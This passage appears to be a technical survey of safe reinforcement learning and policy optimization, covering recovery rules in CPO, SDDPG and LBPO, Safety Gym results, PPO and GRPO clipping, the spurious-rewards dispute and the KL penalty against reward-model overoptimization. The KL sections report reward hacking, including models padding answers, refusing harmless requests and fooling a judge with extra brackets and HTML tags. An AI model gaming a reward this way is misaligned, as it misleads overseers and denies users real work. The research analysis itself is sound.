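Sikchi and colleagues tested their account of the recovery rule on a second method as well. SDDPG, which Yinlam Chow and colleagues introduced in 2018, enforces safety separately in each situation instead of through one average. It uses a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that here works as a running cost allowance. SDDPG takes a safe policy, calculates how much of the cost limit it leaves unused, and spreads the remainder over time:

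$$\hat{\epsilon} = (1-\gamma)\,(d - D(\pi_k))$$

In every situation, the new action's predicted long-run cost may then exceed the old action's by at most $\hat{\epsilon}$. Suppose the limit is 25, the current cost is 15 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Then $\hat{\epsilon}$ is 0.1 per step, which adds up to 10 over the discounted future, so the total can't exceed 25. If the policy proposes an action that would break this condition, SDDPG replaces it with a nearby action that meets it. This replacement, called a projection, is SDDPG's stated mechanism.

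The guarantee depends on knowing the true long-run cost of each action, which SDDPG has to estimate. Each projected policy also depends on the policies before it, so the program would have to store them all. SDDPG instead trains an ordinary network to imitate the projected policy, and errors in the imitation can lead to violations. The original code was unavailable, so Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own version and added a line search that checks the safety condition. Their results may partly reflect these choices.

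Their new method, LBPO, uses the same allowance without a projection. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$-\beta \log\left(\hat{\epsilon} - \text{extra predicted cost}\right)$$

This penalty, called a barrier, rises towards infinity as the extra cost approaches the allowance. The number $\beta$ controls how cautious the policy is. In practice, LBPO also uses a linear approximation of the objective at the current policy, where the extra cost is zero and the barrier's slope is $\beta/\hat{\epsilon}$ times that of the predicted cost. Within one update, the barrier therefore acts as an ordinary cost penalty whose weight grows as the allowance shrinks. With $\beta = 0.005$, the weight is 0.05 for an allowance of 0.1 and 0.5 for an allowance of 0.01. A line search enforces the hard limit by shortening any step that breaks the safety condition.

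### The BACKTRACK experiment

The name BACKTRACK is easy to misread because optimization researchers call the usual kind of line search, which goes back along the proposed step, a "backtracking line search". Sikchi and colleagues use "backtracking" for the recovery rule, and their experiment doesn't test the line search.

The experiments used the 12 tasks in OpenAI's Safety Gym, which combine three robots with two kinds of task at two levels of difficulty. Point is a simple robot that moves and turns, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. In Goal tasks the robot travels to a series of places, and in Push tasks it pushes a box to them. Hazards, vases and pillars add to the cost. Each method trained for 20 million time steps, with 30 episodes of 1,000 steps before each update, so a run had about 670 updates. The results are averages over three seeds.

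The first figure in each cell below is the share of policies during training whose cost exceeded the limit of 25. The second is the final policy's reward as a share of the reward of PPO with no safety constraint. Each task name ends with the task's difficulty level.

| Task | CPO | SDDPG | BACKTRACK | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 79% / 45% | 78% / 45% | 85% / 67% | 4% / 48% |
| CarGoal1 | 89% / 8% | 54% / 10% | 79% / 50% | 3% / 38% |
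| CarGoal2 | 57% / 17% | 68% / 22% | 84% / 16% | 0% / 21% |
| CarPush2 | 49% / 40% | 23% / 37% | 79% / 40% | 3% / 43% |
| DoggoPush2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 37% / 14% | 33% / 20% | 46% / 31% | 4% / 26% |
| Average of the 8 Point and Car tasks | 55% / 21% | 49% / 30% | 68% / 45% | 6% / 38% |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery alone explains the performance of CPO and SDDPG. The averages support a weaker claim. Almost every policy trained with unconstrained PPO broke the limit. CPO reduced the share of policies that did so by about 63 percentage points and BACKTRACK by 53, or 85% as much. The 85% figure includes the four Doggo tasks, on which CPO learned almost nothing. On the other eight tasks, BACKTRACK achieved 72% of CPO's reduction and 64% of SDDPG's.

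The remaining gap between CPO and BACKTRACK is unlikely to be due to chance. BACKTRACK had more violations than CPO on nine tasks and fewer on only one. If the two methods were equally safe and the tasks were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the figures come from three seeds and no spread was published for them.

BACKTRACK also earned about twice as much reward as CPO on average, so some of its extra violations may have come from getting more done. The comparison is fairer on the two Point and Car tasks where the methods earned almost the same reward. On CarGoal2, 84% of BACKTRACK's policies were unsafe compared with 57% of CPO's, and on CarPush2 the figures were 79% and 49%. CPO's special update seems to have helped on both. On CarGoal1, however, CPO had more violations and earned far less reward.

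### How much recovery explains

Counting unsafe policies is a harsh way to measure CPO, because CPO aims for the limit itself whenever more cost would bring more reward, as in the first row of the invented example. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that on its simpler tasks the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. If costs vary randomly around a limit of 25, about half of the policies will exceed it, even if none exceeds it by much. CPO's average of 55% on the Point and Car tasks is therefore compatible with a special update that works as intended. LBPO keeps a margin below the limit, which lowers its count of unsafe policies. The average size of the violations would better show whether CPO was holding the cost near the limit or repeatedly losing control of it.

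The number of recovery steps is better evidence for Sikchi and colleagues, since CPO took about as many as BACKTRACK in many cases. If CPO took all of these steps because an ordinary update couldn't restore safety, it must often have been well over the limit. But the broader description of the rule leaves some doubt about which steps Sikchi and colleagues counted.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests why the special update might fail. An agent moves on a plane for ten steps, and both its reward and its cost are its distance from the starting point. With fewer samples for estimating cost, violations by CPO and SDDPG increased quickly, while LBPO's increased less. An update that targets the limit needs a good estimate of where the limit is. On PointGoal2, one of the 12 main tasks, even training on cost alone never produced a safe policy, so recovery couldn't have worked there either.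 On that task, 75% of CPO's policies and 34% of LBPO's broke the limit.

Of the conditions in the factorial design, the experiment tests recovery alone and both parts together, but not CPO's special update without recovery. The comparison also changes other details, such as the trust region, which BACKTRACK takes from LBPO, and the amount of random variation in actions, which CPO learns and LBPO keeps fixed. The result shows that recovery can produce most of the reduction in violations, but not how much the special update would achieve alone.

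LBPO needs an audit as well. It had far fewer violations than CPO and still earned more reward, so preventing violations is possible on most of these tasks. Raising $\beta$ made its policies more cautious, so the barrier seems to have an effect. However, Sikchi and colleagues chose $\beta$ from four values, varying the choice by task, and did not test LBPO without its line search. Since the barrier acts only as a cost penalty within each update, the line search could account for much of LBPO's safety.

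### Newer methods that change or remove recovery

Several recent methods treat the recovery rule as a problem to solve. C-TRPO, by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, builds the cost limit into the trust region. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence:

$$\frac{m - x}{m} - \log\frac{m - x}{m} - 1$$

Here $m$ is the unused part of the cost limit and $x$ is the predicted rise in cost. With 10 units left, a rise of 5 adds 0.19 to the measured distance, a rise of 9 adds 1.40, and a rise of 10 makes the distance infinite. C-TRPO therefore predicts that every policy inside the trust region is safe. But the formula is undefined once the policy is over the limit, so C-TRPO also switches to reducing cost alone. To avoid repeatedly switching back and forth, it uses hysteresis, meaning that training returns to its usual objective at a different cost level from the one that started recovery.

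In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) replaced this arrangement in a successor to C-TRPO called C3PO. They list dependence on recovery as one of C-TRPO's drawbacks. C3PO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the predicted cost rises by more than a set share of the unused limit. The penalty still works when the policy is over the limit, so training never ignores reward completely.

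SB-TRPO instead calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them to achieve a fixed fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction, normally 75%. In the invented example, recovery reduces cost by 10 and loses 8 points of reward, while SB-TRPO would reduce cost by 7.5 and lose 5.5 points. SB-TRPO is designed to eliminate violations. When the cost limit is zero and the fraction is 100%, its idealized update is the same as CPO's, including recovery.

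The paper tests these methods on eight tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of zero. It also includes FOCOPS, which solves almost the same problem as CPO with less computation. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that FOCOPS has no comparably effective way of dealing with an unsafe policy. FOCOPS is therefore the nearest available substitute for a version of CPO without recovery. The safety figures below are averages over the eight tasks.

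| Method | Training when over the limit | Episodes without a violation | Tasks with positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Cost only, if no ordinary step would restore safety | 89% | 2 of 8 |
| C-TRPO | Cost only, with hysteresis | 88% | 2 of 8 |
| C3PO | Reward minus a cost penalty | 86% | 4 of 8 |
| SB-TRPO | A mixture of reward and cost steps | 79% | 8 of 8 |
| FOCOPS | No comparable recovery rule | 62% | 7 of 8 |

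The methods with a cost-only phase were the safest but performed worst on the tasks. FOCOPS was less safe than CPO on seven tasks and equally safe on the eighth, as one would expect if recovery steps provide much of CPO's safety. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, because FOCOPS also learned from much smaller batches and had twice CPO's KL limit.

On all eight tasks, C3PO earned more reward than C-TRPO, and its safety was within five percentage points of C-TRPO's. A penalty may therefore make a separate recovery phase unnecessary. However, C3PO also calculates its updates differently, which might account for some of the extra reward.

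*SB-TRPO* also measures the angle between each update and the direction that would increase reward. For CPO and C-TRPO, the angle was mostly 90 degrees or more. The paper cites this as evidence that both methods spend much of their time in recovery. This is plausible because the cost limit is zero, so any cost makes a policy unsafe. But an ordinary CPO update can also reduce reward when the policy is over the limit, as the second row of the invented example shows. A direct count of recovery steps would be more convincing, and the result may not hold for the usual limit of 25.

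Ablations of SB-TRPO unexpectedly showed that much of its low cost on three tasks depends on something outside its stated mechanism, the lack of a *critic*. A critic is a second network that predicts future reward and cost. The other methods use one, but SB-TRPO leaves it out, partly to save computation. When the researchers added a critic, average cost rose from 15 to 36 on one task, from 16 to 38 on another and from 18 to 25 on the third, while reward rose to between two and five times its previous level. Removing the critic from CPO and C-TRPO had no clear effect. Raising SB-TRPO's required fraction of cost reduction from 60% to 90% gave more safety and less reward, as expected from the stated mechanism. The researchers kept the line search in all of these experiments.

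FCPO, Sun and colleagues' method, avoids recovery steps by changing the problem so that it always has a solution. It lets the policy exceed the limit but adds a penalty proportional to the excess. In theory, if the penalty is large enough, no update increases a violation, and once the policy is safe, updates improve reward without breaking the limit. The practical version uses PPO's clipping and stops an update early if the KL divergence grows too large. It kept the average cost below 25 on six of eight tasks, while CPO did so on four, and it earned more reward than CPO on all eight.

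These results give little evidence about which part of FCPO is responsible. Changing the size of the penalty from 5 to 40 made little difference, but that test left every component in place. P3O, an older method with a similar penalty, stayed below 25 on only three tasks. Sun and colleagues credit FCPO's advantage to its trust region and to the way it splits the problem into smaller ones, but they did not test it with either removed. The comparison also uses models trained with a single seed and evaluated with ten. On the CarCircle task, the published rewards and costs for CPO and P3O, including their spreads, are identical to the last digit, so at least one entry is probably a copying error.

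*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, November 2026) also intervenes only when the policy seems unsafe. When a learned cost estimate exceeds the limit, the method samples nearby actions, looks for one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it while continuing to pursue reward. The correction switches off when the estimate falls below the limit. The switch is the stated mechanism, as in CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost, and here it depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be wrong and adjust it using the average cost observed in recent training.

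## Clipping in policy updates

TRPO's KL limit and line search take a lot of computation for a large network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm often used in RLHF, replaces them with clipping, which takes much less. The stated mechanism is that clipping keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data, as a trust region would.

### What clipping does to an update

PPO compares the probability of each action under the new and old policies, and maximizes the average of the second expression below:

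$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \qquad\qquad \min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

$A$ is the advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose training has raised an action's probability from 50% to 65%, so the ratio is 1.3. The table shows this case for a good action and a bad one, along with two cases where the probability has fallen to 35%.

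| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped value | Clipped value | PPO uses | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, the value stays at 1.2 no matter how likely the action becomes, so its gradient is zero. In the second row, the policy has made a bad action more likely, and PPO keeps the gradient so that training can undo the mistake. Clipping removes the gradient only where the policy has already moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours.

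Removing a gradient doesn't bring the policy back, though. All actions share one network, so updates made for the sake of other actions can carry the ratio in the first row from 1.3 to 2, and clipping does nothing to oppose this. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, call this a lack of corrective gradients. Their method, SPO, replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

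$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2$$

For an advantage of +1, this expression peaks at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.3 its slope is −0.5, so the update lowers the probability. Xie and colleagues report that SPO outperformed PPO, particularly with large networks.

Clipping also has no effect on the first step of each round. In each round, PPO collects a batch of data and takes several steps on it. At the start, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1, which is within the clipping range. The size of the first step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. If that step moves a ratio from 1 to 3, clipping will not bring it back. If training takes only one step per batch, clipping never has any effect.

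Keeping the ratio in range doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. For example, suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a batch contains only the first. Training could leave the first action at 50% and cut the third almost to zero. The sampled action's ratio would be 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one would grow without limit as the third action's probability approached zero.

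### The code around the clipping

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked whether clipping was what made PPO better than TRPO. They found nine changes in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper left out or mentioned only as details, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. They call these *code-level optimizations*. The code rescales rewards, normalizes the agent's observations, and cuts off extreme values of both. It also limits the overall size of the gradient, limits how much the critic's predictions can change, and sometimes lowers the learning rate over time. The other two changes concern the networks' starting parameters and activation functions.

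"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" first tested four of PPO's implementation details in all 16 on/off combinations on two simulated robots, searching for the best learning rate each time. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the choice of starting parameters each made a large difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards.

The main experiment compared five algorithms on three simulated robots, and each estimate is based on at least 80 trained agents. The last three columns give the average reward.

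| Algorithm | Limit on updates | Code-level optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Standard set | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | Clipping | None | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | None | Chosen by search | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL divergence | None | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL divergence | Chosen by search | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect of the algorithm by comparing PPO with TRPO+ and PPO-M with TRPO, and taking the larger difference. They measured the effect of the code-level changes in the same way, comparing PPO with PPO-M and TRPO+ with TRPO. The effect of the algorithm was 242 on Walker2d, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid. The effect of the code-level changes was 557, 421 and 444, respectively.

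These measures don't show which algorithm won. On Walker2d, PPO beat TRPO by 242 when both had the code-level changes but lost by 56 when neither did. Averaging the effects, as in a factorial experiment, gives 93 for the algorithm and 408 for the code, a stronger contrast than these measures give. On Humanoid, TRPO+ beat PPO by 224, enough to make the average effect of switching to PPO negative.

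PPO-NoClip is the more direct test of clipping. It matched full PPO on Humanoid, scored 6% lower on Hopper and 13% lower on Walker2d, and beat PPO-M on all three. Clipping therefore wasn't necessary for good results. However, the 95% intervals for Walker2d don't overlap, so that gap is too large to be chance.

PPO-NoClip also had its own search over the code-level changes, while full PPO used the standard set, so the comparison may favor PPO-NoClip. The search chose policy learning rates about five to eight times smaller than full PPO's, probably because small steps partly substituted for clipping. If so, an engineer who removed clipping but kept PPO's usual learning rate could get much worse results than those in the table.

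Engstrom and colleagues also measured whether clipping works as explained. On Humanoid, the largest ratio regularly exceeded the bound in all three algorithms they measured, including the two trained with clipping, PPO-M and full PPO. Yet the average KL divergence stayed small, comparable to TRPO's limit of 0.07. The largest ratio in a batch of about 2,000 actions is a strict measure, because a single action can exceed the bound while the rest of the policy hardly changes. But the KL divergence kept rising in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. Both used the same clipping, so the code-level changes must have caused the difference. The falling learning rate is an obvious candidate.

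All of these results concern reward, and none of the tasks has a separate measure of safety. A change that reduces reward by 13% could change the number of accidents by more or less than that.

### Stopping when the ratios drift

If clipping doesn't hold the ratios in place, training could simply stop using a batch once they have drifted too far. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, tested this with a method called ESPO. It removes clipping and, after each pass of optimization, calculates the average distance of the ratios from 1:

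$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |\rho_i - 1|$$

When the ratios' average deviation from 1 exceeds 0.25, ESPO discards the batch and collects new data. Four actions with ratios of 1.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.9 have an average deviation of 0.2, so training continues. If the ratios become 1.5, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.3 and training on that batch ends. The rule has some theoretical support, since the paper proves that the average deviation limits how much worse the new policy can be than predicted.

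The evidence against clipping is strongest on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With clipping limits of 0.9 and 1.1 and a falling learning rate, PPO's ratios still spread from 0.007 to 4.5, and more passes over each batch widened the spread. ESPO earned clearly more reward than PPO on Ant, Walker2d and two humanoid tasks, and on three harder humanoid tasks from another benchmark.

The comparison also included a widely used version of PPO from OpenAI's Spinning Up code, which keeps clipping but stops early when the estimated KL divergence passes a threshold. On four tasks, it did much better than PPO with clipping alone, and its ratios stayed well bounded. Early stopping, an incidental part of that code, was apparently limiting the ratios, which is the stated purpose of clipping.

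The main experiments test clipping alone, stopping alone and both together, but not a version with neither, so they don't show how much clipping achieves by itself. Each result comes from five runs. The researchers were testing their own method, though they tried many clipping ranges for PPO and used the best one. ESPO also depends heavily on its threshold. A value of 0.25 worked on most of these robots, but a language model might need a different one.

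### Clipping in language models

Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that most open reasoning models use a relative of PPO called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program marks each one right or wrong. GRPO has no critic, so it calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, but clipping applies to each token separately.

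Clipping rarely takes effect in this kind of training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that usually fewer than 1% of tokens are clipped. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the share never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, or about four tokens in an answer of 4,096. One reason is that the learning rate is only 0.0000005, so the ratios change very little.

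Clipping can matter even if it seldom acts. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model without clipping, its score on a mathematics test rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 its gradients exploded and performance collapsed. This supports the original explanation that clipping prevents destructive updates, though it is only one example. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points when models trained on randomly corrupted rewards.

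Researchers disagree about how to repair clipping. SPO pulls the ratio back, while *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) does nearly the opposite and clips all four cases in the table above. This removes the corrective gradient in the second row, which can become very large when the ratio is high. The paper reports better accuracy and more varied answers than GRPO on Qwen3 models. The two repairs have so far been tested in different settings, so the success of one is only weak evidence against the other.

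### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, rewarding each answer with 50% probability whether or not it was correct. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, although random rewards should teach a model nothing useful. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

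Random rewards reinforce and penalize correct answers equally often, so the two effects cancel on average, even though Qwen was usually right. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping upsets this balance. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper bound, a ratio of 1.2, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Clipping therefore never stops updates from raising the token's probability, but it does stop them from lowering it further once it falls below 72%. A token at 5% can reach both bounds, at 6% and 4%. Over many random updates, likely tokens should tend to become more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

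Qwen often works through a problem by writing Python code, though it has no means of running the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the others. After training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. This is a good minimal baseline, and it suggests that most of the gain from training with random rewards could come from bringing out an existing skill.

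To test clipping's role, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. One switched it off in the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that training took only one step per batch, which keeps every ratio at 1. None of these runs reproduced the steady gain. However, repeated runs without clipping were very unstable, and some reached high scores by chance. The 2025 paper offered clipping bias as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision states more firmly that GRPO has such a bias and uses it to explain the result.

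Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training algorithms on the same Qwen model. With random rewards, scores stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient or a close relative of it. Scores changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, which add shortcuts such as clipping and normalization, but GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a separate test with two equally good choices and no language model, GRPO drifted towards the choice that was more likely at the start, as Shao and colleagues' account predicts. However, the inconsistent scores are evidence against that account as an explanation for a reliable gain, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of GRPO's other shortcuts.

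Another objection is that much of the reported gain was not real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had understated how well the models performed before training. In its summary of the paper, Graphcore Research subtracts about 15 points for this, which leaves gains of roughly 5 points from random rewards and 15 from correct ones. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on the incorrect baselines replied that a better test might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues agreed that ideally every model would be retested in the same way. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score significantly, which is why that score is so uncertain.

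Chen and colleagues repeated the clipping experiment with almost the same settings and got a different result. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping made the model's choices more predictable and removing it made them more varied, but scores could rise either way. On this evidence, clipping isn't necessary for the gains. However, both teams found large differences between runs and used different software and prompts, so neither set of runs gives a reliable estimate of the average effect.

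The same paper calculates that clipping's contribution to an update is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part. This calculation is weaker evidence than the repeated runs because, with random rewards, the unclipped pushes point in random directions and largely cancel, while a bias adds up. In the simplest case, a consistent push 17 times smaller than the random ones equals their combined effect after about 300 answers, and each batch here contained 2,048.

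Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, in which stronger models gain because random rewards do them less harm. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, the expected loss of useful signal is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. It is also 1.75 when only two are right, so the formula alone doesn't show an advantage for strong models. The expected loss equals the signal that correct rewards would have given, so the average signal is zero. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for accurate models, but not why they improve. The experiments do fit the general pattern, since a strong Llama model gained from random rewards while a smaller Qwen model did not.

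Qwen may also have seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards makes Qwen retrieve memorized answers. Memorization could explain some of the gains on MATH-500, but it can't explain them all if models also improve on problems they have never seen.

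In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such improvements in the open model OLMo-2. They took one copy of the model from the end of its general training and another from shortly after it began a stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. They then trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set of answers.

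| Source of the answers | Copy in training | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set of answers, so the model's existing abilities must matter, not only the quality of the rewarded answers. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that the odd results in this area of research depend on how well the model could already do the task. Mao and colleagues saw a similar ordering of OLMo checkpoints with a form of supervised fine-tuning, which has no clipping.

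The best run reached 80%, but the average gain in its group was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best of the 16 runs required checking their answers, which introduces information about correctness that the random rewards don't contain.

These 2026 results make it unlikely that clipping alone explains the gains, though it may contribute. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 keeps the clipping explanation, and Chen and colleagues' rebuttal appeared at the ICLR conference the same year. Mao and colleagues' paired design could help settle the question. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same answers and rewards, one with clipping and one without, over enough seeds to measure the average difference.

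## The KL penalty as a stopping rule

The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far a language model moves from its starting point over the whole of training, whereas clipping limits only each update. The stated mechanism is that a model near its starting point produces answers like those the reward model was trained to score, so the scores stay reliable and are harder to hack.

Hacked answers, which raise the proxy reward but not the gold reward, are often easy to recognize. Some are needlessly long or refuse harmless requests, and one model learned to fool its judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags.

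### What the penalty does to a model

Training with the penalty maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which gives the reward at the end of the answer but penalizes each token by $\beta$ times the change in its log probability. If training raises a token's probability from 10% to 40% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty for that token is 0.14. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that training without it can settle on a few high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

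For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, the policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but the reward model scores the bad answer two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the bad answer's share rises to 7%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 36%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ to 97%.

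The numbers would be the same if the rare answer really were better, so the penalty holds back real improvements as much as exploits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly objects that staying closer to the starting model still means maximizing a flawed reward, only over a smaller set of policies, and argues for correcting the reward instead.

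### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how gold reward changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so the gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then used PPO to train a language model to raise the proxy reward, with no KL penalty in most experiments.

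Gold reward rose at first and later fell. The results fitted this curve well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which makes $R$ peak later and at a higher value.

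The peak lies where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The table shows an illustrative case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 8.00 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0 |

On this curve, any rule that stops training at a KL divergence of about 20 does equally well, whether it's a penalty or a fixed number of updates. The rule needn't be exact, since stopping at half that divergence loses only 5% of the gain and stopping at double loses only 7%.

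Gao and colleagues then varied the penalty weight, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made training level off at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at a given divergence was the same for every weight. They therefore call the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping". The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, so the proxy overstated the quality of the penalized models by a wider margin.

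Stopping after a set number of updates can have the same effect as the penalty. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the number of updates. If $d$ rose by 0.01 per update, training in the example would reach the peak after 448 updates.

This result is compatible with the stated mechanism, because distance from the starting model determined how much gold reward the model gained or lost. But a penalty would be more useful than stopping training early only if it led to better answers at the same distance, and Gao and colleagues found no sign of that. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the drift in every run.

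The resemblance has a theoretical basis. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that when the penalty weight $T$ is very large, finding the best penalized policy is equivalent to taking one natural policy gradient step, the kind TRPO takes, with a learning rate of $1/T$. Doubling a heavy penalty therefore halves the step. With the lighter penalties common in practice, the model moves much further and the equivalence no longer holds.

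The usual account also seems right about why gold reward eventually falls. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and of equal variance, gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy and never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

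A KL threshold that works for one training method may not work for another. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, reaches a KL divergence of only about 5.9 with 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. Model size seems to matter less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

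### Later tests of the penalty

DPO's objective includes a weight that limits KL divergence in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods with seven weights and three model sizes, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The same curve fitted the results, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Comparing only the final models would miss those better checkpoints.

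In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict these scores, then used its predictions as the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B. KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge's scores.

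The researchers consider this result consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding. The sweep shows that a penalty of ordinary strength can fail to halt training in time. It leaves open whether a penalty can do better than stopping training early, because it covers only one judge and one policy, and a heavier penalty might have held the model near its peak.

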